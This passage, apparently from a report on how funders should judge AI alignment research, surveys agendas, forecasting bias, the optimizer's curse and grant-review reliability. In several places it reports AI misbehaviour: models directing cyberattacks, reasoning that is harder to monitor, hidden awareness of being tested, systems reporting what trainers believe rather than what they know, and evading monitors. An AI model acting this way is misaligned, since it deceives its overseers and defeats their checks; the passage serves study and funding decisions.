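A funder who followed the literature would have seen sparse autoencoders at their most popular just as a leading team was moving away from them. Arb Research listed 44 outputs on sparse coding, the agenda that includes these autoencoders, for the year to November 2025, the most of any interpretability agenda. Pragmatic interpretability had three. Publication counts lag behind changes in research priorities because papers take months to write and students finish the projects they have started.

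Despite DeepMind's judgement, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called autoencoders valuable for studying safety behaviours and described using their features to monitor other conversations. It also warned that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature readings, and that many features track dull things such as syntax. A proposed fix averages the activity over a whole turn before training the autoencoder. A model acting as judge chose the averaged features over ordinary ones as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But the averaged features were less accurate for picking out a particular turn from ten, at 74% compared with 95% for ordinary features.

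Cammarata, one of the people who first described superposition, raised a more basic challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the field misread its founding evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model that seemed to hide a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks the circuit was doing something ordinary, and he knows of no second published example of such a circuit. He also estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions in one modern language model have a single main function. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, on its most generous measure.

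Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what counts as a single job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives it some support. The paper tested whether plain neurons, which need no extra training, are useful for safety work. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If Cammarata is right, a reviewer in 2020 could have learned a lot by asking for a second example of superposition in a real network. That would have taken little effort compared with the years of work that followed.

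Anthropic's own team has also changed course. Lindsey said in December 2026 that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had turned towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models are thinking.

One reason is that reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that someone has to work out why Claude and other systems have misbehaved, including by directing cyberattacks at real people and systems. The team also wants to predict how training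 will affect the alignment of future models.

These reasons mean that nearer problems have become more urgent, not that full understanding is impossible, so it would be a mistake to record the old agenda as refuted. The new agenda is at least easier to score, because by the middle of 2028 a funder could look up which of the team's methods developers use.

### Three agendas that remain unproven

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, the judge could supervise systems much more capable than she is. In support, the paper showed that with perfect play, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE. Researchers believe this class is much larger than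 the one she could settle by checking a single system's argument.

The first debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. An automated judge that saw only six pixels of each image identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when two competing programs chose them. Later tests have given mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short arguments for both sides didn't help people answer hard questions about a text they had little time to read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that human judges who couldn't see the text got 88% right after a debate between language models, against 60% without one. The same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate beat advice from a single model that might be lying, but didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

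By 2020, Christiano had helped find a deeper problem. He and Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can build an argument so long that neither side can locate the flaw. Theorists have since proposed new rules to deal with this, so work on the agenda continues, but eight years after the first paper it has got no further than partial replication.

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Christiano, introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge with the example of an AI system guarding a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and tricks the cameras. The system knows the diamond is gone, but its trainers see only the footage. Training therefore rewards answers that look right to them, and the system may learn to report what a person would believe instead of what it knows. ARC wanted a training method that would prevent this in every case it could imagine. It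 held a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for promising ideas, but nobody solved the problem.

In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues seemed to make progress on an easier version of the problem. They searched a model's internal activity for a direction that behaved like truth, giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. On average, their method was about four percentage points more accurate at answering questions than asking the model directly. A year later Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that many other features pass the same test. When they inserted an irrelevant character's opinion into the text, the method could detect that opinion instead of the truth.

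In 2026 a different technique did something close to what the agenda is named for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the technique revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. ARC would not count this as a solution, because nothing guarantees that the descriptions are true. ARC has moved on to mathematical explanations of network behaviour. According to Arb Research, it now aims to predict a network's outputs with accuracy that is certifiably at least as good as that of estimates from running the network on samples.

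Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British agency ARIA, aims to provide mathematical guarantees about the risk from an AI system's actions. David Dalrymple, who designed it, proposed that experts write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as a power grid, and a precise statement of what counts as safe there. An AI system would then have to prove that its proposed actions keep the risk below a stated level, and a "gatekeeper" would block any action without such a proof. Arb Research points out that this approach doesn't depend on eliciting latent knowledge but does require matching the terms in the mathematical model to things in the world, which is also a hard problem. Teams have published work on parts of the scheme, but the important thing to forecast is whether the complete scheme can run something people depend on. ARIA both funds the work and judges whether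 it has succeeded.

### What successive lists of agendas show

The Shallow Review, published every year since 2023, is the nearest thing to a registry of alignment agendas. Some entries, including natural abstractions and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, have stayed on the list under the same name. The 2023 edition listed Dalrymple's proposal and Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's work on provably safe systems separately, but by 2025 both came under "Guaranteed-Safe AI". OpenAI's Superalignment had its own entry in 2023, and its work is now listed under the name of its method. Cyborgism, a plan to speed up alignment research by pairing people closely with language models, is no longer listed among the agendas with public output.

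An agenda can be missing from an edition even though work on it continued. Arb Research redrew its categories in 2025 and says they are now "less charisma-based and more about solution type", so an agenda known mainly by its leader's name could drop off the list while its researchers carried on. The editions also differ in how thoroughly the compilers searched. The number of links went from about 200 to 300 to 800, while the field grew by about 20% a year, which alone would have taken 300 links to only about 360.

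The compilers try to track failures. They moved agendas with no public output that year to the bottom of the list and inactive ones to a "Graveyard", and they usually asked the people involved about work the list might have missed. But they use only public information and admit that they mostly capture work that is already easy to write up. The list would therefore omit an idea that someone tried for six months and dropped without publishing, and such failures are the most important ones to count when estimating a base rate.

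### Why there is no base rate

We can't calculate a success rate from the seven histories above, partly because it is unclear how far each agenda got. The table below shows how far each one got under a strict and a generous reading of the evidence.

| Agenda | Furthest stage, strictly | Furthest stage, generously |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Deployed systems | Deployed systems |
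| MIRI's mathematics | First result | Replication, since outsiders checked proofs |
| Superalignment | First result | Frontier models, since the student was GPT-4 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Replication | Deployed systems, since Anthropic uses them to study its models |
| Debate | First result | Replication |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Stated idea | Deployed systems, if other teams' methods count |
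| Safeguarded AI | Stated idea | First result, on parts of the scheme |

Either one or three of the seven agendas reached deployed systems. Even if the seven were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 0.4% to 58% with one success, and from 10% to 82% with three. The sample is also biased, because these agendas are well known for having attracted money, able people or an early result. The rate for an unknown team with a new idea could be much lower.

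The rate also depends on who judges. MIRI's leaders judged MIRI's research, and DeepMind's interpretability team judged its own tools. A team's report that its own work has failed is fairly credible, because admitting failure goes against the team's interests. But teams don't have to report failure. Most can let an agenda lapse by starting something else, and an outsider can't easily tell an abandoned project from a slow one.

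Successes are harder to check, since a team can choose a target it can hit. Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating privacy, and it found a fix for all ten without making the models less capable. Counted as separate projects, these would give a success rate of ten out of ten. But in its announcement of the work, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and better benchmark scores are only part of that success. Machine unlearning, for example, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead, so a funder who looked only at the lower test scores would have recorded a success.

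Failed agendas have also produced useful concepts and organizations. MIRI researchers and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" in a 2015 paper on how to build an AI system that doesn't resist correction or being switched off. They found no satisfactory design, but corrigibility is now a research topic of its own. ARC never solved its diamond problem, but the evaluations team it set up became METR, an independent group that tests what frontier models can do. If a funder had backed ARC for its theory in 2022, METR might be the most valuable thing the money helped produce, but a record of whether the theory succeeded would omit it.

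## Why forecasts of chosen projects run too high

Without a base rate for alignment agendas, a funder has to rely on people's forecasts, often starting with those of the team that wants the money. Forecasts for the projects that win funding tend to be too high for two reasons. First, people are often too optimistic about their own work. Second, a funder who selects the proposals with the highest estimates will tend to select ones that somebody has overestimated, even if every reviewer is honest and none is biased toward optimism.

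### Researchers forecasting their own trials

The best evidence on optimism comes from medicine. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each gave the probability that their own trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its main measure, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish by the date in the public registry. The researchers then checked the outcomes. The last column of the table shows the AUC, which measures discrimination.

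| Event | Trials scored | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Brier score from base rates | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The investigators' forecasts of results were no more accurate than guessing 50% every time, and their forecasts of recruitment and timing were much less accurate. A third of the investigators gave their trial at least a 90% chance of finishing on time.

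The investigators had some ability to tell which trials would work (AUC 0.76). If each had lowered the forecast of a positive result by 16 percentage points, the Brier score would have fallen from 0.25 to about 0.22, slightly better than forecasting the true rate for every trial. Lowering the timing forecasts by about 59 points would have cut their Brier score from 0.52 to about 0.17, but forecasting the true rate every time would have scored 0.12. These corrections rely on hindsight, but they suggest that a funder should discount a team's forecast of its results and, if a base rate is available, use that instead of the team's forecast of its finishing date.

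Only 16.7% of the investigators replied, though in most respects they resembled a sample of those who didn't. Nobody paid them for accuracy, and some may have given high numbers to show confidence in their trial rather than to state what they believed. Only 104 trials had reported results by the time of the analysis, and Benjamin and colleagues suspect that trials with good results were more likely to have reported. This probably makes the investigators' forecasts look more accurate than they were.

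Trial plans also look optimistic. Before a large trial, its designers choose the size of benefit they want to be able to detect. *‘Optimism bias’ in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials* compared planned and observed benefits in American cancer trials published between 2007 and 2017. The observed benefit was at least as large as planned in only 9.8% of them, compared with the roughly half that would be expected if the plans were unbiased guesses. This evidence is harder to interpret, because detecting a smaller benefit takes more patients, and designers who know they can't recruit enough may assume a large benefit even if they don't expect the drug to work that well.

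### People forecasting other people's studies

If a personal stake causes the optimism, people should be more realistic about other people's trials. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked each of 137 oncologists about five trials then under way in their own specialty. The average forecast chance of success was 34%, and 40% of the trials succeeded, so the oncologists were slightly too pessimistic if anything. But the study covered only about fifteen trials across three specialties, so the six-point gap could easily be chance.

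The oncologists were right on average, but their forecasts weren't useful for choosing between trials. Their AUC was 0.52, almost the same as guessing, and their Brier score was 0.29, worse than always forecasting 50%. Averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25 but not the AUC, which was 0.43.

A later study, *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023), was more encouraging. It collected 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials from 148 specialists in breast and blood cancers. Some of the specialists, chosen at random, first practised on five finished trials and learned how accurate they had been. The practice made no clear difference. Brier scores were 0.21 with training and 0.22 without it. But both groups beat a constant forecast of 50%, and their AUCs of 0.73 and 0.70 were close to what the investigators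 achieved on their own trials. It isn't clear why these specialists did so much better than the oncologists. With so few trials in each study, two or three surprising results could account for much of the difference.

Outsiders can be far too optimistic as well. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked cancer researchers whether other laboratories could repeat six published experiments in mice. On average the researchers gave a 75% chance of another statistically significant result. Five of the six replications had results by then, and none had succeeded. Experts on the exact topic did slightly worse than other experts, with Brier scores of 0.61 and 0.52, though the difference was borderline. When every replication fails, the most pessimistic forecaster gets the best score, so the study can't distinguish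 skill from pessimism. Published findings are also selected, because journals favour striking results, so the second cause of high forecasts may have contributed here too.

The most direct test of whether having a stake in a project affects forecasts is small. In *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020), 71 neurology experts forecast the results of three trials, and some of them were co-investigators on the trial they were forecasting. The co-investigators were about as accurate as the independent experts and no more optimistic about the treatment. Only 18% of all the experts beat a noncommittal forecast. Co-investigators may care less about a trial than the person leading it, and three trials are too few to settle the question, but the result is evidence against the idea that replacing insiders with outsiders would remove most of the bias.

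Outsiders are not always overconfident either. In *SciPredict* (2026), scientists predicted the outcomes of other people's experiments in their own fields. They were right only about 20% of the time, but they were well calibrated, so a funder could have known which predictions to trust.

### What is missing for alignment researchers

Nobody has published a study comparing alignment researchers' forecasts of success for their own projects with the results. These researchers may be as optimistic as the trial investigators, or less so. Many are pessimistic about AI, but they can expect a catastrophe and still overrate their own plans for preventing it.

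The nearest evidence comes from *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). Of the researchers' predictions for six AI safety experiments, 39.8% were fully right, 27.6% were partly right and 32.6% were wrong. The predictions did not include probabilities, so they do not measure how optimistic the researchers were.

Before Owain Evans and his colleagues announced that a model trained to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, they showed researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, according to Evans's account, which Boing Boing (2025) reprinted. Surprise ratings can show that experts failed to anticipate a result, but they don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate a Brier score.

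Before the experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve coauthors estimated the probability that an AI agent, given an unpublished research question, could write a paper that the question's original authors would accept. Seven put the chance at 30% or less, four between 40% and 60%, and one at 95%. The experiment produced two papers, and the original authors rejected both. Two papers are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting accuracy, and the forecasts were about an AI agent's work rather than the coauthors' own.

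### The optimizer's curse

Now suppose that nobody is optimistic. Each proposal has a true value, and each reviewer's estimate equals that value plus an error that is as likely to be too high as too low:

estimate = true value + noise

The funder backs the proposal with the highest estimate. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision analysis at Duke University, showed that such a funder should expect disappointment, and named the effect the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the chosen proposal C and the one that is truly best B. The estimate for C is at least as high as the estimate for B, because the funder chose C. The true value of C is no higher than that of B, because B is the best. Therefore:

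estimate of C − true value of C ≥ estimate of B − true value of B

The right-hand side averages zero, since B is the best proposal whatever errors the reviewers make. So the left-hand side, the funder's disappointment, averages zero or more. The average is above zero if the errors sometimes lead the funder to choose the wrong proposal.

If three proposals are equally good, the highest estimate will be too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. With ten equally good proposals, the average is 1.54. When the proposals differ in true value, the funder picks the best one more often and the overestimate shrinks, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) recalculates the case of three proposals whose true values are one noise standard deviation apart. The funder picks the best of them 73% of the time, and the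 average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 in the original paper.

Picking the proposal with the highest estimate causes less overestimation when the estimates share the same errors. Take two equally good proposals, each with an even chance of an estimate that is too high or too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the funder will then pick a proposal whose estimate is too high. If both estimates depend on the same assumption, such as how soon AI will reach some level of ability, they are too high or too low together, and the chance is only 50%. The funder may still be badly wrong about both proposals, but choosing between them doesn't make the error worse.

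A funder with 20 proposals can work out how far its chosen projects are likely to fall short of their forecasts. Suppose the true values follow a bell curve and their correlation with the estimates is 0.3, where 0 means the estimates are worthless and 1 means they are perfect. Estimates and true values are both measured in standard deviations of true value above the average proposal.

Noise makes the estimates more spread out than the true values. In this model the correlation equals the standard deviation of the true values divided by that of the estimates, so the estimates have a standard deviation of 1/0.3, or 3.3. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the top estimate at 1.87/0.3 = 6.2. The expected true value is the estimate multiplied by the square of the correlation, so the chosen proposal is worth only 0.09 × 6.2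 = 0.56 on average.

| Proposals | Correlation | Average top estimate | Average true value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.68 |

Choosing the project with the highest estimate is still the right policy, since a random pick would be worth 0 on average. A longer list of proposals leads to more disappointment but also to a better choice, so a funder shouldn't shorten the list just to avoid disappointment. Better estimates both improve the choice and reduce the disappointment.

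The two causes also interact. Some teams exaggerate more than others, which adds noise to the ranking, so the funder tends to pick the teams that exaggerate most. If every team exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the funder could subtract the excess. Selection may also explain part of what looked like optimism among the trial investigators. An investigator usually tests the treatment that seems most promising to her, so her forecast would tend to be too high even if she had no bias. Selection explains missed deadlines less well.

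Having several funders can cause the same problem for a single proposal. Auction theorists call it the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize most. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* extends the reasoning to people who act for the common good. If five donors independently assess a proposal and any of them can fund it alone, the most favourable estimate will be too high by an average of 1.16 standard deviations of the noise. A donor who learns that four others have turned a project down should therefore lower her estimate, unless she knows something they didn't.

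### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar projects:

corrected estimate = average + *r*² × (estimate − average)

Here *r* is the correlation between estimates and true values. Suppose 20 teams propose tools for finding hidden goals in AI models, and similar tools have raised the detection rate by an average of 4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3. If *r* is 0.3, the highest estimate among the proposals will be about 23 points. The corrected estimate is 4 + 0.09 × 19, or 5.7 points.

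If every estimate is equally noisy, the correction doesn't change the ranking, only how much the funder should expect to get for the money. That can still matter a lot, because a tool worth buying for a benefit of 23 points may not be worth buying for a benefit of 6.

The correction can also change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. If reviewers expect 10 points from a refinement of an established method and 20 from a new idea, and their estimates have a correlation with results of 0.8 for refinements and 0.3 for new ideas, the corrected estimates are 7.8 for the refinement and 5.4 for the new idea. The refinement now ranks first.

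How far this correction lowers the estimate for a new idea depends on how much new ideas really differ in value. The value of *r*² is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences. If the true values of new ideas had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 3, with the same noise, *r*² would rise from 0.09 to 0.52 and the corrected estimate for the new idea would be 12.4, putting it first again. The correction also assumes that true values follow a bell curve. If a few agendas are instead worth hundreds of times as much as a typical one, an extremely high estimate is more likely to be true and needs less correction. Much of the disagreement about speculative alignment research is probably about how these true values are distributed, and funders have almost no data on that.

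Companies with plenty of past results can make the correction work. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a more elaborate version and evaluated it at Meta. Their version removed more of the bias than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

An alignment funder has no such record, but could get part of the information from the proposals themselves. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical analysis, as Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), and this kind of analysis can estimate the average and the spread from the whole set of options. The funder could also estimate *r* by having two people score every proposal independently, since the correlation between their scores equals *r*² in the simple model above. However, reviewers who share a mistaken theory will agree with each other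 anyway, which would raise the correlation and lead the funder to correct too little.

Ben-Haim doubts that decision-makers can usually find the probabilities this remedy needs. He suggests setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the option that would still reach it after the largest error:

robustness = (estimate − minimum) / typical size of the error

In the example, the typical error is about 2.3 points for the established method and 9.5 for the new idea. For a funder who needs at least 5 points, the established method has a robustness of 2.2 and the new idea 1.6, so the funder should pick the established method. A funder who needs at least 15 points has to pick the new idea, because even the uncorrected estimate for the established method is below 15. Choosing by robustness avoids assumptions about the average agenda, but the funder still needs to know how large the errors are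 and has to decide how many points are enough.

### Whether researchers' optimism does any good

Benjamin and Kimmelman, in *The Research Optimist's Defense*, considered five defences of unrealistic optimism in clinical research. They found some force in all five, but thought none was enough to dispel their moral concerns. Most new drugs fail, so one defence is that someone with a realistic view of the odds might never start. Perhaps funders should want optimistic researchers for the same reason.

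Optimism may well make a team work harder or persist after early failures. The forecasting studies didn't test this, since they measured only how accurate the forecasts were. Even if it is true, it gives the funder no reason to believe the team's forecast. Long shots can also be worth funding at realistic odds. London and Kimmelman argue in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* that well-designed trials that fail still provide evidence about theories of disease and the limits of existing drugs. Suppose an alignment project has a 5% chance of a result worth 100, and otherwise yields a lesson worth 2. Its expected value is 6.9, which justifies a cost of 4. If the team puts the chance at 30% and the funder believes it, the funder will expect 31.4 and may turn down a better project to pay for this one. Rewarding high forecasts also puts teams that forecast honestly at a disadvantage.

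Two of the other defences are about measurement. The first is that nobody can assess optimism objectively. This is plainly wrong for finishing dates, but it is a serious point in alignment, where the most important forecast is how much an agenda will reduce the risk of catastrophe. The second is that researchers aren't used to probabilities, so their numbers may not mean what they seem to. The trial investigators did answer almost entirely in multiples of five, and their most common forecast for results was 50%. But their forecasts were still informative, since they separated successes from failures fairly well.

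Reviewers can mark down a team's claims, but to do it well they need to know how much that team exaggerates. Picking the best-looking proposals also favours the teams whose exaggeration they have missed. Both problems weaken a fourth defence, that oversight cancels out any optimism.

A funder can stop relying on researchers' forecasts without changing how researchers think. The failure of Doussau and colleagues' training is some evidence that short courses can't fix those forecasts. But for finishing dates, replacing the investigators' forecasts with the base rate for other trials would have cut the Brier score from 0.52 to 0.14. Alignment funders could collect a similar base rate with little effort, because the investigators' survey could be finished in five minutes. If Coefficient asked every grantee for a finishing date and a probability of meeting it, it would know within a few years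 how much to discount the next grantee's forecast.

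## How well reviewers and grantmakers tell good proposals from bad

A funder who distrusts what teams say about their own projects can ask other experts. Those experts may disagree, in which case the decision depends on who happened to read the proposal, or they may agree and be wrong. Researchers know much more about disagreement than about error, because measuring disagreement takes only two scores for the same proposal, while errors take years to become apparent and often never do.

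### How far reviewers agree

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks panels of scientists to score grant applications. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reproduced this process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. It found no agreement among the reviewers about which applications were better, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each of these reviewers turned weaknesses into a score consistently, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

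The complete lack of agreement is probably partly due to the choice of applications, since all 25 were of high quality. Agreement is usually measured by reliability (formally, the intraclass correlation), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. If all the applications are good, they differ little, and most of the variation comes from differences between reviewers. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) raised this objection to the result and showed that reliability among the best applications can be zero even when reviewers agree across the full range of quality.

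Reviewers' combined scores can be much less reliable when all the applications are strong. Their reliability is about 0.6 when the sample includes weak applications, according to *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*. If the same reviewers scored only the best 18% of those applications, the reliability would fall to about 0.24, even though they would be judging just as well as before.

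Reviewers still disagree a lot about ordinary applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Under Smith and Winkler's correction, a funder with one review of reliability 0.23 should expect a proposal's true quality to differ from the average by only about a quarter as much as its score does.

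Adding reviewers helps, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If one review has reliability *R*, the average of *k* independent reviews has:

reliability of the average = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

The table below applies this formula to the Research Council of Norway, where *R* was 0.23. The last column assumes that scores and merit follow bell curves and that the funder backs the top-scoring tenth of proposals.

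| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability of their average score | Share of funded proposals that are truly in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 64% |

Picking at random would give 10%, so even one reviewer is much better than none. But with four reviewers, about the usual number at these funders, half the funded proposals would be the wrong ones. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) shows more generally how reviewers' agreement and the share of proposals funded together set a minimum rate of wrong selections. Even these figures overstate how well reviewers choose, because "merit" here means only the average opinion of a very large number of similar reviewers, including any mistakes they share.

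Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what they had expected. Specialists may notice more things worth arguing about, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Most of the variation in disagreement came from how a particular reviewer responded to a particular application. Only 3.1% came from stable differences between reviewers, such as some being harsher than others.

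Reviewers may be better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Chance alone would produce part of this gap. If reviewers each approved a fifth of applications at random, a second reviewer would agree with 80% of the first one's rejections but only 20% of the approvals. Although reviewers usually agreed that poor applications fell below the funding line, their scores for these applications were further apart than their scores for the top ones.

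### Whether scores predict later output

Danielle Li and Leila Agha matched the scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 to the papers, citations and patents that followed. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that they had 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-up patents. These differences remained when Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publication records, so the reviewers had learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

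Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. The AUC for predicting which grants would get more citations than the median was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Grants in the top two percentiles got more citations than the rest, but 17% of the grants with a perfect score got none.

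These results conflict less than they seem to. In Fang and colleagues' figures, a score ten points better was associated with about 96 more citations on average, roughly a third of the 291 that the average grant in Li and Agha's sample received. But the standard deviation was 574, so the difference is too small to reliably show which of two particular grants will be cited more. Following the scores would therefore help an agency that makes thousands of awards a lot, but would help a small funder choosing between two good proposals very little.

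Both analyses cover only projects that the NIH funded, so they can't measure how well reviewers screen out hopeless proposals. Suppose the relationship between scores and citations is the same for all applications as in the top fifth. The correlation of 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found would then rise to about 0.19 if every applicant had received a grant, but the scores would still explain less than 4% of the variation in citations.

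An alignment funder reviewing its record has the same problem, since it mostly knows what became of the projects it backed. It could learn more by following up with rejected applicants, some of whom will have found money elsewhere. It would also need a better measure than citations.

### Alignment researchers judging research proposals

The closest equivalent in alignment to the NIH studies is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, using human judgments for comparison. The team took 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have prompted them. They added some questions of their own and discarded the weaker ones, leaving 45. Claude then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total. One was to test whether an AI system that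 can see how its monitor behaves is better at evading that monitor.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. Four of them read each proposal. They worked alone for about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four more minutes and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers in different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better.

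| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, but the 53% covers all judgments and the 68% only the confident ones. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Among confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but the difference could easily be chance because there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. The results support paying attention to confidence better than they support discussion, although confident judgments made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion.

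The 53% is not much worse than the general record of grant review. At the reliabilities Hesselberg and colleagues found, two reviewers would prefer the same proposal 56% to 59% of the time. The proposals in TASTE were also unusually alike, because one model had written them all, each comparison in the table was between answers to the same question, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out the weaker ones. As with the 25 NIH applications, this left few differences for reviewers to agree on. Agreement might well be higher for the more varied proposals a real funder receives.

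Baig and colleagues built their final test using only pairs of proposals that one researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart after discussion. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and other researchers agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the time. A funder's reviewers will probably agree less often, because a funder can't leave out the close decisions. Still, a reviewer's confident preference seems more trustworthy when the scores are far apart. For pairs that answered different questions, agreement among confident judgments rose from 64% to 79% when the gap was at least two points.

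The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance. Each model's margin of error is roughly ten percentage points. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. It apparently gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the judges had been instructed not to focus on that. The comparison with people is also biased in their favour, because they had discussed their choices and the models had not.

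Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement.

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
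| Unclear whether the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and gaps in knowledge account for about a third of the disagreements, and more time or a conversation with the applicants could settle many of them. The two largest causes, differences in how reviewers weigh criteria and in what they expect from the research, account for 44% and are harder to remove. A funder can at least set the weights by telling reviewers how much it values novelty compared with tractability. Differences in expectations concern facts nobody knows yet, and many of these differences can be resolved only by doing the research.

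TASTE measures whether experts agree, not whether they are right. Nobody carried out the projects in its 92 pairs to see which one in each pair did better, so a researcher who disagreed with the majority might have had the better judgment. Interpretability researchers in mid-2024 would probably have agreed that sparse autoencoders deserved more money, less than a year before Google DeepMind's team gave them lower priority.

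### Experts rating whole research areas

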